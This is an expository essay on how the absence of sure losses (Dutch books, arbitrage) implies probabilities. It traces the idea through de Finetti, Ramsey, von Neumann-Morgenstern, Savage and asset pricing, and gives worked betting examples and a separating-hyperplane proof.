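# How the absence of sure losses implies probabilities, and how this differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's derivation of expected utility

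## Two ways to arrive at expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in economics and statistics, and is also widely used in philosophy. In this theory, an agent, such as a person or a firm, assigns a probability to each way the world might turn out and a number, called a utility, to each outcome it might receive. It then chooses the option with the highest average utility, using the probabilities as weights.

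Hardly anyone carries out this calculation, and *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium* (Nau and McCardle, 1991) points to a large body of psychological research in which people cannot or will not behave as if they did. Many decision theorists instead defend the theory as a standard of rationality, using representation theorems. The theorist writes down conditions on an agent's behaviour that mention no calculation, then proves that any agent meeting them behaves as if it were maximising a weighted average, whatever goes on in its head.

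The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern assumed that the agent already knows the chance of each outcome, and derived the agent's utilities. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti instead derived the agent's probabilities, assuming only that the agent bets money and avoids sure losses.

### States, gambles, prices and utilities

Suppose three horses, A, B and C, run a race that cannot end in a tie. A *state* is one complete way an uncertain situation could turn out, so the race has three states, one for each possible winner. A *gamble* is a list of payoffs, one for each state. The gamble (44, −19, −36) pays the agent 44 dollars if A wins and costs it 19 dollars if B wins or 36 dollars if C wins. Financial economists call such a list an asset, since a share of stock is also worth different amounts in different states.

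A *probability distribution* over the states is a set of non-negative weights that sum to 1, for instance 0.4 for A and 0.3 each for B and C. The gamble's *expected value* is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its state's weight. Here that is 17.6 − 5.7 − 10.8 = 1.1 dollars.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome according to how much it is worth to the agent. Say the agent owns 100 dollars and its utility is the square root of its wealth. The gamble would leave it with 144, 81 or 64 dollars, which have utilities of 12, 9 and 8. The *expected utility* is the average of those utilities weighted by their probabilities, 4.8 + 2.7 + 2.4 = 9.9. Refusing the gamble leaves the agent with a utility of 10, so it refuses, even though the gamble gains money on average, because it is averse to risk. At a tenth of the size, the same gamble has an expected utility of about 10.004,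 so the agent accepts it. Over small enough stakes, a smooth utility function is nearly a straight line, so expected utility and expected value lead to the same choices. De Finetti's approach relies on this, which is why bets in this literature are usually small.

A ticket that pays 1 dollar if A wins and nothing otherwise is the gamble (1, 0, 0). If the agent is willing to either buy or sell it at 40 cents, then 0.40 is its *betting rate* on A. Buying the ticket at that price means accepting the gamble (0.60, −0.40, −0.40), and selling it means accepting (−0.60, 0.40, 0.40). De Finetti called the price of a general gamble its "prevision". Nau and McCardle similarly define a gamble as acceptable if the agent is at least as happy to take it as to do nothing, in any small positive size that an opponent picks.

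### Chances that nobody supplies

An agent is given the chances at a roulette wheel, but not in a horse race, an election or next year's copper market, where de Finetti thought that no objective chances existed. *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions* (Maggis, 2023) quotes a passage in which he declared that probability does not exist and compared belief in objective probability with belief in phlogiston and witches.

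Why should an agent that has never learned any chances act as if it had them? It might bet on hunches or copy its neighbours. Nau observes in *Research Summary* that real economic agents often look more like rule-followers and imitators than optimisers. A hunch does not obviously involve weights, let alone non-negative weights that sum to 1.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's derivation assumes numerical chances from the start, so it does not explain where probabilities come from. Their agent chooses among *lotteries*, which are lists of outcomes with given chances. The outcomes can be anything. If the agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy a few consistency axioms, then outcomes can be assigned utilities such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The known chances make it possible to measure these utilities. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a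 week at the seaside for certain and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of a trip round the world and a 30 per cent chance of staying at home. If the trip has a utility of 1 and staying at home has a utility of 0, then the week at the seaside has a utility of 0.7.

De Finetti's derivation measures payoffs in money and starts without any probabilities. The agent posts prices or accepts bets on the states, and the only requirement is that no combination of the bets it accepts loses it money in every state. Such a combination is a *sure loss*. Philosophers call it a Dutch book, and in finance it is an arbitrage opportunity for whoever takes the other side. An agent is *coherent* if it is not open to a sure loss. If the agent is coherent, and if acceptable bets remain acceptable in combination, then there is a probability distribution under which none of the accepted bets has a negative expected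 value. A betting rate of 0.40 on horse A becomes a probability of 0.4. This answers the question about the horse race, at least for bets, but it doesn't help to value a week at the seaside, because every payoff is already a sum of money.

Nau (2025), in *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions*, calls these theories mirror images. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory the outcomes are personal and the probabilities are given, while in the other the outcomes are given amounts of money and the probabilities are personal. He finds the same set of axioms in both, but thinks the theories differ greatly in practice. Bets for money exist, other people can observe them, and an incoherent bettor actually loses money. Generally, none of this is true of preferences among lotteries over private experiences.

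That comparison favours the approach Nau has spent his career developing, but using money to measure belief has its own difficulty. In *Research Summary*, Nau explains that the probabilities an agent reveals by betting are proportional to its true probabilities multiplied by the value of an extra dollar to it in each state. Someone who has bet their savings on horse A may pay much more than the expected payout for a ticket that pays if A loses, because they would need the money more in that case. An observer who assumed the ticket price reflected only belief would overestimate how likely that person thinks A is to lose.

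### Constraining stated beliefs, and proving that a probability exists

Textbooks often present the betting theorem as the rule that your stated degrees of belief must obey the probability axioms. Another form of the theorem is that some probability distribution fits what you do, with no mention of stated beliefs. These two claims have different starting points and face different objections.

In *The subjective theory*, Gillies explains the rule about beliefs with a betting experiment. Ms A, a psychologist, wants to know how strongly Mr B believes that an event will happen. Mr B names a number q. Ms A then picks a stake S, which can be positive or negative but must be small relative to Mr B's wealth. Mr B pays her q times S and receives S if the event happens. He doesn't know when he names q whether he will be betting for or against the event, so he gains nothing by raising or lowering the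 number. Gillies takes q to measure Mr B's degree of belief. A set of such numbers is coherent if and only if it satisfies the axioms of probability: no number is negative, a certain event gets 1, and the numbers for two events that cannot both happen add up to the number for "one or the other".

All of this starts from numbers that Mr B has supplied. A critic can object that Mr B may have no exact degree of belief, or that he may have one but it differs from the rate at which he would bet. Gillies accepts betting as a reasonable measure of belief in many cases, but not for belief in a universal scientific law.

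Nau and McCardle begin with a list of gambles that the agent accepts, without requiring the agent to assign a number to anything. In the race, for example, the agent might accept both (2, −1, −1) and (−1, 2, −1). The weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 give each gamble an expected value of 0.2, so the agent is behaving as one with those probabilities might. Any other distribution that gives at least one third each to A and B fits equally well.

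Now suppose the agent also accepts (−2, −2, 3). This gamble is worth taking only if C has a probability of at least 0.4, which is impossible if A and B have a third each. So no distribution fits the agent's behaviour, and the agent is now exploitable. An opponent who trades it five units of each of the earlier gambles and three of the new one takes exactly 1 dollar from it whichever horse wins. (The units can be as small as one likes.) Nau and McCardle prove that, in general, either a fitting distribution exists or the accepted gambles can be combined into a sure loss, but not both.

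When an agent prices a ticket on every event, as in de Finetti's theorem of 1931, coherent prices are themselves the probability distribution. Maggis gives the corresponding result for an agent who prices only some gambles: the prices are coherent exactly when some probability distribution reproduces every one of them as an expected value. The argument derives the existence of this distribution from coherence rather than assuming it.

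The existence claim therefore assumes less about the agent than the rule about beliefs does, but it also establishes less. The distribution may not be unique, and calling it the agent's opinion requires further argument. De Finetti settled the matter by defining the agent's probabilities as nothing more than the agent's prices.

Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who arrived at the subjective theory independently, first treated a degree of belief as a psychological quantity. In his essay "Truth and Probability", he described it as roughly the extent to which a person is prepared to act on the belief. In a 1929 note, "Probability and Partial Belief", he dropped this view and took probability to be a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

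### From Ramsey to Nau

Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926 and read much of it to the Moral Sciences Club in Cambridge, but it was not published until 1931, after his death. De Finetti said that he had a complete exposition of his own ideas by April 1928, and he published first, in 1930. Gillies concludes that the discoveries were fully independent. Ramsey died without knowing of de Finetti's work, and de Finetti probably first read Ramsey in the late 1930s or later, when his own views were already settled. De Finetti's early papers used money for the stakes, but Ramsey worried that large money bets distort the measurement and small ones bore people, so he built a theory of utility and used utility for the stakes.

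In 1931 de Finetti described a bookmaker who must accept any bet, for or against, at the rates he has posted. He conceded that a person's love or fear of risk may influence a single bet more than belief does. But whatever the bookmaker feels about risk, if his rates break the laws of probability, an opponent who spots the mistake can win from him with certainty. In his better-known paper of 1937, de Finetti proved each law separately by asking whether a system of linear equations has a solution. Mathematicians later recognised these proofs as instances of the duality theorem of linear programming, the branch of mathematics that optimises linear quantities under linear constraints.

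Von Neumann and Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944 and added the proof of their utility theorem in the second edition of 1947. In the same decade, the statistician Abraham Wald showed that in finite problems any *undominated* decision procedure minimises expected loss under some probability distribution over the states. A procedure is undominated if no available alternative does at least as well in every state and better in some. In 1954 Leonard Savage, also a statistician, derived probabilities and utilities together from an agent's preferences among *acts*, which assign outcomes to states without giving the states probabilities. Savage's system largely eclipsed de Finetti's, which relied on money bets. De Finetti himself had called it an apparent limitation of such bets that they left no room for a curved utility function. Bayesian statisticians continued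 to use sure-loss arguments through the 1960s and 1970s, chiefly against frequentist methods.

Financial economists rediscovered the theorem in the 1970s, and Stephen Ross's 1976 paper is usually cited as the landmark. In their version, a market offers no arbitrage if and only if there is a probability distribution under which every asset's expected payoff, discounted at the riskless interest rate, lies between its buying and selling prices. Maggis quotes a passage that calls this de Finetti's theorem "with discounting thrown in", found forty years late and without credit to him. Maggis attributes the neglect to the 1931 paper being written in Italian prose with little mathematical formalism. The finance theorem differs slightly from de Finetti's because it often excludes not only sure losses but also trades that can lose in some state and can never gain.

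In his 2025 book, Nau presents the main theorems of subjective probability, expected utility, Savage's combination of the two, game theory and asset pricing as fairly minor variations on the principle of no arbitrage. Each field uses the same geometric result, the separating hyperplane theorem, to derive numbers such as probabilities or utilities from the absence of arbitrage or a similar consistency condition. Nau includes von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, although their lotteries need not involve money, and an agent that violates their axioms may have nothing an opponent could take.

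## The Dutch book argument against inconsistent betting rates

In 1931 de Finetti described a bookmaker who must accept any bet at the rates he has posted. In the Dutch book argument, philosophers use the same arrangement to argue that a rational agent's degrees of belief must obey the axioms of probability. The origin of the name is uncertain. The philosopher Alan Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, mentions a theory that traces it to shrewd Dutch merchants of the seventeenth century, but he considers the theory speculative. In 1955 R. Sherman Lehman wrote that bookmakers used "dutch book" for a set of bets on which a foolish bettor loses whatever happens.

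### A bet against each violation

As in Gillies's experiment with Ms A and Mr B, the agent names a betting rate q for each event, and an opponent chooses the stake S, which sets the size and side of the bet. The agent gains (1 − q)S if the event happens and loses qS if it does not.

Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, describes an opponent who knows the agent's rates but has no information about the world that the agent lacks. The opponent needs only those rates to inflict a sure loss, and better information would not help. An opponent who knows that horse B will win can take money from almost anyone, but the same bets would have lost him money if another horse had won. Hájek points out that the opponent doesn't even need bad intentions, since a kindly one could accidentally offer bets that guarantee a loss.

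The first axiom rules out negative probabilities. Suppose the agent's betting rate is −0.10 on a ticket that pays $1 if horse A wins. The agent considers the ticket worth less than nothing, so it will pay someone 10 cents to take it. If A loses, the agent loses 10 cents. If A wins, the agent also owes the ticket holder $1, so it loses $1.10.

The second axiom gives a certain event probability 1. One of A, B and C is certain to win. If the agent's rate on this is 0.90, the opponent buys the ticket from the agent for 90 cents and collects a dollar. If the rate is 1.20, the opponent sells the agent the ticket for $1.20, and the agent gets back only a dollar.

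Since A and B cannot both win, the additivity axiom requires the rate on "A or B" to equal the sum of the two separate rates. Say the agent's rates are 0.30 on A, 0.30 on B and 0.50 on "A or B". The opponent sells it the first two tickets and buys the third from it. The agent's gains and losses in dollars are then:

| Winner | Buys A at 0.30 | Buys B at 0.30 | Sells "A or B" at 0.50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
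| A | +0.70 | −0.30 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| B | −0.30 | +0.70 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| C | −0.30 | −0.30 | +0.50 | −0.10 |

The agent pays out 60 cents and takes in 50 before the race starts. Whatever it wins on the ticket for A or the ticket for B, it owes to the holder of the ticket for "A or B", so it loses 10 cents whatever the result. In every state, its net gain is the rate on "A or B" minus the sum of the rates on A and B. If the rate on "A or B" had been 0.70, the opponent would have reversed all three trades and the agent would again have lost 10 cents. With stakes of 1,000 dollars, it would have lost 100 dollars.

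These constructions prove that if an agent's betting rates violate the axioms of probability, then some set of bets at those rates loses the agent money in every state. Philosophers call this result the Dutch book theorem.

### The converse theorem

If agents who obeyed the axioms were also open to sure losses, the theorem would still be true, but it would give nobody a reason to obey them. Hájek compares this with warning people that they will eventually die if they violate a rule, when those who follow it will die too.

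In 1955, John Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse, that if a set of rates obeys the axioms, no set of bets at those rates guarantees a loss. For a finite number of bets, this can be shown by using the agent's own rates as probabilities. A ticket bought at its rate q gains 1 − q with probability q and loses q with probability 1 − q, so its expected value is q(1 − q) − (1 − q)q = 0. Changing the stake or the side of the bet leaves this at zero, and so does adding more such bets, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. A combination that lost money in every state would have a negative expected value, so no such combination exists. If the rate on "A or B" in the table had been 0.60, for example, the three trades would have come to zero whichever horse won.

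De Finetti also put the result in the form of a game, which Hájek simplifies. The Agent assigns a number to each state, and the Dutchman sees the numbers and chooses the stakes. He then pays her the total from her bets in whichever state is best for her. He can always keep this total at zero by choosing stakes of zero. If her numbers obey the axioms, he can do no better, because her payoffs average zero when weighted by those numbers and so cannot be negative in every state. If her numbers violate the axioms, he can choose stakes that leave her with a loss even in her best state.

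The converse depends on what counts as a bet and as a sure loss. Kemeny and Lehman allowed only finitely many bets. Their theorem also does not rule out books that use other kinds of bets, such as a series that an opponent offers over time as the agent's beliefs change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a further difficulty. Nothing can be both red and green all over, but this is not a truth of formal logic. If the axioms demand a rate of 1 only for truths of logic, an agent can obey them all, bet against this statement and be certain to lose. This difficulty arises when the argument is supposed to cover everything a person believes, but not in the horse race, where the list of states settles in advance what can happen.

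### From the theorem to a claim about rationality

The theorem and its converse are mathematical results about betting rates and bets, and they involve neither belief nor rationality. To conclude that anyone's beliefs are irrational, a philosopher must add premises, and Hájek lists three: an agent's degrees of belief match its betting rates; if a Dutch book exists at those rates, the agent is open to losing money to an opponent whatever happens; and an agent open to such a loss is irrational. He does not dispute the theorem, but he finds problems with all three premises.

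The premise that beliefs match betting rates may fail for mathematical statements. If you know that a statement is either provable or refutable, but have no idea which, it seems reasonable to be 50 per cent confident in it. Yet at a rate of 0.50 you are certain to lose to an opponent who takes the right side, because the statement is either necessarily true or necessarily false. If you had to post a rate, the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that you might do better to guess 0 or 1, which would give you a chance of escaping the loss but would not express your evidence.

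The premise about being open to losses assumes, among other things, that an agent willing to take each bet separately will take them all together. De Finetti needed this assumption too, but people can have good reasons to refuse the combined bets.

The last premise has drawn the most ridicule. Few people ever meet an opponent who knows their betting rates and wants to exploit them, and anyone who does can decline to bet. Hájek observes that going to Venice exposes you to the possibility of a painful death there, which is hardly a reason to stay away. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter tried to meet this objection in 1976 by starting with situations in which the agent has to bet. If the opponent is also competent and trying to maximise his winnings, posting incoherent rates is a mistake. But this only shows which rates to post in an unusual situation, and it does not follow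 that incoherent beliefs are irrational for people under no such pressure. Even a real threat might not establish that they are irrational. Hájek cites a remark by the philosopher David Christensen that if a Bayesian Thought Police tortured everyone who violated the axioms, violating them would be unwise, but not in the sense that defenders of the argument have in mind.

### Bets that guarantee a gain

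Hájek also objects that the bets can be reversed. If the agent takes the other side of every trade in the table, it sells the tickets on A and B for 60 cents in total and buys the ticket on "A or B" for 50, so it gains 10 cents whichever horse wins. Swapping the buyer and the seller in any Dutch book likewise turns a sure loss into a sure gain. So an agent that violates the axioms is open to sure gains, and by the converse theorem an agent that obeys them is not. One could argue on parallel grounds, in what Hájek calls the "Czech Book Argument", that a rational agent ought to violate the axioms.

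Hájek also found a repair, which the Stanford Encyclopedia dates to 2008. The argument so far has considered only fair bets, meaning bets at exactly the agent's own rate. Hájek proposes to count favourable bets as acceptable too. For example, an agent with a rate of 0.40 on horse A would happily buy the ticket for 30 cents.

An agent that obeys the axioms can also make sure gains if it accepts bets that are better than fair. Suppose its rates are 0.40 on "A wins" and 0.60 on "A does not win", and someone offers it a ticket on each that pays $1 if the statement is true. The first ticket is priced at 30 cents and the second at 60. The agent buys both, paying 90 cents for a certain dollar. But only agents that violate the axioms can be led into sure losses, since an agent that obeys them accepts only bets with an expected value of zero or more, and no combination of these can lose in every state.

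The repair removes the symmetry, but it doesn't make losses more likely than gains. An incoherent agent with generous opponents would still make money. If incoherence were a fault only because it loses money, this agent's incoherence would not be a fault.

### Books without money

Many defenders of the argument reply that the money was only an illustration. Ramsey wrote that if someone's beliefs violated the laws of probability, his choices would depend on how his options were presented, which would be absurd. He added that a cunning bettor could make a book against such a person, but said little more about it.

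In the table's example, a ticket on A and a ticket on B together pay exactly what a ticket on "A or B" pays in every state, yet the agent values the pair at 60 cents and the single ticket at 50 cents. The opponent collects the difference, but on this reading the agent's fault is holding both valuations, and it would be at fault even if it never bet. The philosopher Brian Skyrms accordingly describes the laws of probability as conditions for valuing a betting arrangement consistently under any description. Armendt calls the fault "divided-mind inconsistency".

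This works better for additivity than for the axiom about certain events. An agent with a betting rate of 0.90 on a single logical truth has valued one ticket once, so it has no second valuation to conflict with the first. Hájek wonders whether its mistake is inconsistency or just a failure to see what follows logically.

Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, objects that Ramsey and Skyrms locate the problem with inconsistent beliefs in the believer's preferences. Suppose I am more confident that it will rain than that it will rain or snow. Something is wrong with my beliefs, and it seems strange to say that the underlying problem is with my preferences. Creatures who had beliefs but no preferences could make the same mistake. Ramsey and de Finetti could avoid this objection because they defined degrees of belief by preferences among bets, but Christensen thinks such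 operational definitions are no more promising in psychology than they were in physics.

Christensen proposes a looser connection, in which a degree of belief of two thirds "sanctions as fair" a bet at odds of two to one. The believer may have good reasons to refuse the bet, such as risk aversion, but other things being equal ought to regard it as fair. If someone can work out how to make a sure profit from a set of odds without knowing anything about the world, something is wrong with the odds, and also with the beliefs of any one person whose beliefs sanction them all. He offers this as intuitive support for the axioms and says it falls well short of a proof.

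Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, two philosophers of science, had already taken a similar approach. They equated a person's degree of belief with the betting rate the person considers fair. On this view, someone whose rates allow a Dutch book considers bets fair that cannot all be fair, much as someone might believe statements that cannot all be true.

In 1997 the philosopher Patrick Maher argued that these arguments fail. Howson and Urbach had explained fairness as neither side having an advantage, and had treated advantage as a basic notion to avoid mentioning preferences or utility. Maher denied that fairness could be explained without them. He also complained that arguments of this kind tend to assume what their most interesting opponents deny. The additivity axiom is an example. A person might consider two bets fair separately but not together, for instance if losing both would leave him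 without the bus fare home. He can then agree that the whole set of bets is a bad deal without contradicting what he said about each one.

Christensen revised his argument in 2004 to deal with such cases. He imagined "simple agents" who care only about money and value every dollar equally, so nothing like the bus fare can interfere. He argued that if incoherent beliefs are defective in a simple agent, they are defective in anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this does not follow, because the simple agent's beliefs sanction the losing bets only in combination with its unusual preferences. Maher's criticism seems right in that the non-monetary readings still need a way of valuing bets, even though they drop the opponent and his profits. Christensen (2001) supports this point in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, where he observes that the rival arguments from representation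 theorems also depend on connecting beliefs to preferences.

### One number for every event

The philosopher Brian Hedden found another assumption in the link between beliefs and betting rates. Suppose an agent believes to degree 0.3 that A will win and to degree 0.5 that A will not. These degrees violate the axioms because they do not sum to 1. The usual argument assigns the agent betting rates of 0.30 and 0.50, so an opponent can buy both tickets for 80 cents and collect a dollar. But the agent would consider the ticket on A a bargain at 30 cents. Weighted by the agent's degrees of belief, the possible gain is 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.21 and the possible loss is 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15. The two balance at a price of 37.5 cents for this ticket and 62.5 cents for the other. These prices sum to a dollar, so the opponent gains nothing. A rate of 0.30 is fair only if the agent believes to degree 0.7 that A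 will not win, which is part of what the argument was supposed to prove.

De Finetti avoids this problem by starting with betting rates and defining probabilities as those rates. But he still requires the agent to have, for each event, a single rate at which it will both buy and sell. Many sensible people would pay up to 20 cents for a ticket on horse A, would sell one for no less than 60, and would do neither at prices in between, so they have no single rate to which the axioms could apply. Hájek describes the extreme case, an agent that never pays anything for a 1-dollar ticket and never sells one for less than a dollar. Nobody can make a Dutch book against this agent, and its prices don't indicate which horse it expects to win.

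## From the absence of arbitrage to the existence of probabilities

To build a Dutch book, an opponent looks for betting rates that violate the probability axioms, such as a negative rate or two rates that don't add up. This works against an agent that has posted a rate on every event, but most agents price only a few things. Someone who trades shares in two copper mines, for example, has no betting rates to check. A more general form of de Finetti's theorem also covers these agents, because it needs only a finite list of prices.

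### The theorem and an example

Suppose an agent trades N assets and there are M states. Write vᵢⱼ for what one unit of asset i pays in state j, and cᵢ for the price at which the agent will either buy or sell a unit. One of the assets is cash, which pays 1 in every state and costs 1, so there is no interest. The agent trades any quantity at these prices, fractions included, and accepts any combination of trades, an assumption that needs a defence of its own. Then exactly one of these statements is true:

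- An opponent can choose quantities qᵢ to buy from the agent, with negative numbers for sales, so that his net payoff Σᵢ qᵢ(vᵢⱼ − cᵢ) is positive in every state j. The agent then has a sure loss.
- There are weights pⱼ on the states, none of them negative and all of them together summing to 1, such that Σⱼ pⱼvᵢⱼ = cᵢ for every asset i. Each price is then an expected value, with the weights as probabilities.

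Suppose the price of copper can rise, hold or fall over the coming year. The agent trades cash, which pays (1, 1, 1) at a price of 1 dollar, and asset A, a mining share that pays (2, 1, 0) at a price of 1.20 dollars. Weights that fit both prices must satisfy p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 1 and 2p₁ + p₂ = 1.2. These two equations leave one of the three weights free, so with p₁ = t, every solution has the form (t, 1.2 − 2t, t − 0.2). All three weights are positive when t is between 0.2 and 0.6. For example, t = 0.4 gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), so the agent is coherent.

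Now the agent begins to trade asset B as well, a ticket that pays 1 dollar if copper rises and nothing otherwise, at a price of 70 cents. B pays (1, 0, 0), so its price has to equal t, and 0.7 is out of range. By the theorem there must be a sure loss. The opponent sells the agent one unit of B for 70 cents, buys half a unit of A from it for 60 cents, and keeps the difference. His gains in dollars are:

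| Copper | Kept at the start | Received on half of A | Paid out on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | +0.10 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.10 |
| Holds | +0.10 | +0.50 | 0 | +0.60 |
| Falls | +0.10 | 0 | 0 | +0.10 |

He never has to use his own money, because half a unit of A always pays at least as much as B. The agent's mistake is to pay 70 cents for B while selling something at least as good for 60, though no single price is absurd.

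### The proof

One direction of the theorem follows by the same argument as Kemeny and Lehman's converse. Under fitting weights, every combination of trades has an expected value of zero, so none can pay the opponent in every state. The other direction, that fitting weights exist whenever no sure loss is possible, is harder to prove.

A graph can show this when there are two states. Suppose a share costs 100 dollars today and will be worth either 120 or 90. The opponent gains (20, −10) by buying one share from the agent and (−20, 10) by selling one. If the horizontal axis shows his gain in the first state and the vertical axis his gain in the second, he can reach every point on a line that slopes down through the origin. Sure gains fill the upper right quarter of the graph, which this line never enters. An arrow at right angles to the line, such as (10, 20), points into that quarter, so both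 of its coordinates are positive. Dividing them by their sum gives weights of 1/3 and 2/3, and the share's expected value under these weights is 40 + 60 = 100 dollars, which is its price.

If the share were going to be worth 120 or 105, the line would slope upwards through the quarter of sure gains, and the opponent could guarantee a gain by buying the share. An arrow at right angles to this line has one positive and one negative coordinate, so it provides no probabilities. Albanese (2026), in *Constructive Probability*, shows that in the general two-state case both weights are positive exactly when the return on the safe asset lies strictly between the two possible returns on the share.

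The proof for M states uses the same picture. *An Elementary Linear Functional Approach to the Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing* (Hürlimann, 2015) gives the proof using only linear algebra and elementary geometry, for the slightly stronger standard that also excludes weak arbitrage. The proof for sure losses is as follows.

Each set of trades gives the opponent a list of M net payoffs, which is a point in M-dimensional space. R is the set of all points he can reach. He can double a trade, reverse it or add another to it, so R is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin. (If every asset nets nothing, as cash does, R is only the origin.) In the copper market before B arrives, each unit of A nets him (0.8, −0.2, −1.2), so R is the line through that point and the origin.

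The sure gains, which are the points whose coordinates are all positive, form a set S. This set is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. R is convex too. If the agent is coherent, R and S have no point in common.

By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat surface can divide any two convex sets that do not overlap. In coordinates, there are numbers pⱼ, not all zero, and a constant k, such that Σⱼ pⱼxⱼ is at most k for every point x in R and at least k for every point x in S.

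Hürlimann proves that such a surface exists by finding the shortest straight line between two sets. A surface that cuts this line at right angles, halfway along, must divide the sets, because a point on the wrong side would allow a shorter connection. A shortest line may not exist, however, since two convex sets can get ever closer without touching, as the region above the curve y = 1/x and the horizontal axis do. Hürlimann avoids this problem by replacing S with a bounded set. One could instead use the points where the opponent gains at least a dollar in every state. This set has flat sides, so a shortest line to R exists. The opponent could scale up any smaller sure gain to a dollar, so the minimum doesn't weaken the result. In the copper example, the shortest line ends at (1, 1, 1) and runs in the direction (13, 10, 7). Dividing these numbers by their sum, 30, gives weights of about 0.433,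 0.333 and 0.233, which is the solution with t = 13/30.

We must still show that the numbers pⱼ behave like probabilities. Suppose some reachable point x had a nonzero weighted sum Σⱼ pⱼxⱼ. The opponent could reverse the trade if necessary to make the sum positive, then scale the trade up until the sum exceeded k. But no reachable point has a weighted sum above k, so the weighted sum is zero for every point in R. The origin is in R, so k cannot be negative, and neither can the weighted sum of a sure gain.

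If p₂ were negative, a gain of one cent in every other state and a large enough gain in state 2 would have a negative weighted sum. But this is a sure gain, and we have just ruled out a negative weighted sum for sure gains. The same argument applies to every other state, so no pⱼ is negative. Since they aren't all zero, their sum is positive, and we can divide each of them by it to make them sum to 1. The weighted sum of every trade in R is still zero. Buying one unit of asset i is a reachable trade, so Σⱼ pⱼ(vᵢⱼ − cᵢ) = 0. Since the pⱼ sum to 1, Σⱼ pⱼvᵢⱼ = cᵢ.

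Nau and McCardle apply this kind of argument to gambles the agent accepts, which an opponent may be unable to reverse. The payoffs the opponent can reach then form a wedge instead of a full line or plane, and the hyperplane only guarantees that his trades have an expected value of zero or less. The person who would pay up to 20 cents for a ticket on a horse, and would sell one for no less than 60, no longer has to name a single rate. She is coherent if some distribution gives the horse a probability of winning from 0.2 to 0.6 and fits the other trades she is willing to make.

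### Finding the weights or the arbitrage

The proof shows that one or the other exists, and linear programming finds it for an actual list of prices. The opponent chooses his quantities qᵢ and a guaranteed gain g. He makes g as large as he can, provided that his net payoff in every state is at least g and g is at most 1. Without the cap, he could scale up an arbitrage forever. If the agent is coherent, the opponent's best result is g = 0, which he gets by not trading. If the agent is incoherent, the opponent reaches g = 1, and his quantities are the arbitrage. In the copper market with B included, he can sell ten units of B and buy five of A.

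Every linear programme has a dual, with one variable for each constraint of the original. Here the variables are a non-negative pⱼ for each state and a non-negative y for the cap. The dual problem is to make y as small as possible while ensuring that the pⱼ and y sum to 1 and that every asset's net payoffs, weighted by the pⱼ, sum to zero. By the duality theorem, the smallest y equals the largest g. For a coherent agent both are zero, so the pⱼ sum to 1 and are the required weights. Solvers normally return the solutions to both problems, so one run gives either the arbitrage or the probabilities. According to Doty's *Arbitrage Opportunities Correspond to Probability Inequality Identities* (2026), Lehman used linear programming in his 1955 proof about betting rates.

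Albanese describes another procedure, which finds the non-negative weights that minimize the sum of squared errors between the implied prices and the actual ones. If the errors are all zero, these are the weights in the theorem. Otherwise, the errors are the quantities the opponent should trade to carry out an arbitrage.

In the copper market with B, the closest non-negative weights are 0.62, 0 and 0.38. They imply prices of 1 for cash, 1.24 for A and 0.62 for B. The actual prices are 1, 1.20 and 0.70, so the errors are 0, +0.04 and −0.08. The opponent should therefore buy 0.04 units of A and sell 0.08 units of B, which is the earlier arbitrage at 8 per cent of its size. This gives him 0.8 cents at the start. The initial gain always equals the sum of the squared errors, here 0.0016 + 0.0064. Albanese proves that the procedure stops after at most M × 2ᴹ rounds, each of which solves one small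 system of linear equations. Either answer is also easy to check by multiplication and addition.

These methods need a list of the states, which can become very long. Thirty unrelated yes-or-no questions have more than a billion possible combinations of answers. Doty studies markets in which people can bet on any logical combination of statements. In his example, someone offers a ticket on the NASDAQ stock index rising 1 per cent by Friday at 40 cents, and a ticket on the S&P 500 doing the same at 50 cents. Others bid 30 cents for a ticket on both indices rising that much and 70 cents for a ticket on at least one doing so. A trader who buys the first two tickets for 90 cents and sells the other two for a dollar keeps 10 cents whatever happens, because the tickets bought pay exactly what the trader owes on the tickets sold.

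A careful trader can see this with four quotes. Doty shows, in computer-checked proofs, that testing a package of such bets amounts to a well-known problem in logic, finding the largest number of statements on a list that can be true together. No known method solves every case quickly, and he concludes that people shouldn't expect to check coherence reliably by hand. An agent with opinions on many connected questions may well be incoherent even if no one, including the agent, can find the losing trades.

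### Wentworth's missing link

In a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, John Wentworth uses the asset-pricing theorem to fill a gap in a familiar series of arguments for expected utility. In the absence of uncertainty, an agent that prefers x to y, y to z and z to x will pay a little for each swap and end up where it began, with less money. If an agent's preferences among a finite set of outcomes contain no such cycles, some utility function fits them. Dutch book arguments then show that if an agent deals with uncertainty by taking weighted sums of utilities, the weights should obey the laws of probability. Neither argument gives a reason to take weighted sums. The complete class theorem, which comes from Wald's work on undominated procedures, does give one, but Wentworth finds it mathematically inaccessible and proposes the asset-pricing theorem as a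 simpler alternative.

Wentworth's informal proof counts equations and unknowns instead of using a hyperplane. To find an arbitrage, the opponent must choose quantities of N assets that satisfy M + 1 conditions, one for each of the M states and one for today's cost. Finding weights means choosing M numbers, one for each state, that satisfy N conditions, one for each asset's price. A system of equations generally has a solution if it has at least as many unknowns as equations. So one expects an arbitrage if there are more assets than states, and weights otherwise. Wentworth acknowledges exceptions, such as surplus assets whose prices happen to agree, and leaves these to a course in linear algebra. He also acknowledges that the weights may be negative or fail to sum to 1, in which case, he says, the usual Dutch book arguments show that there is an arbitrage.

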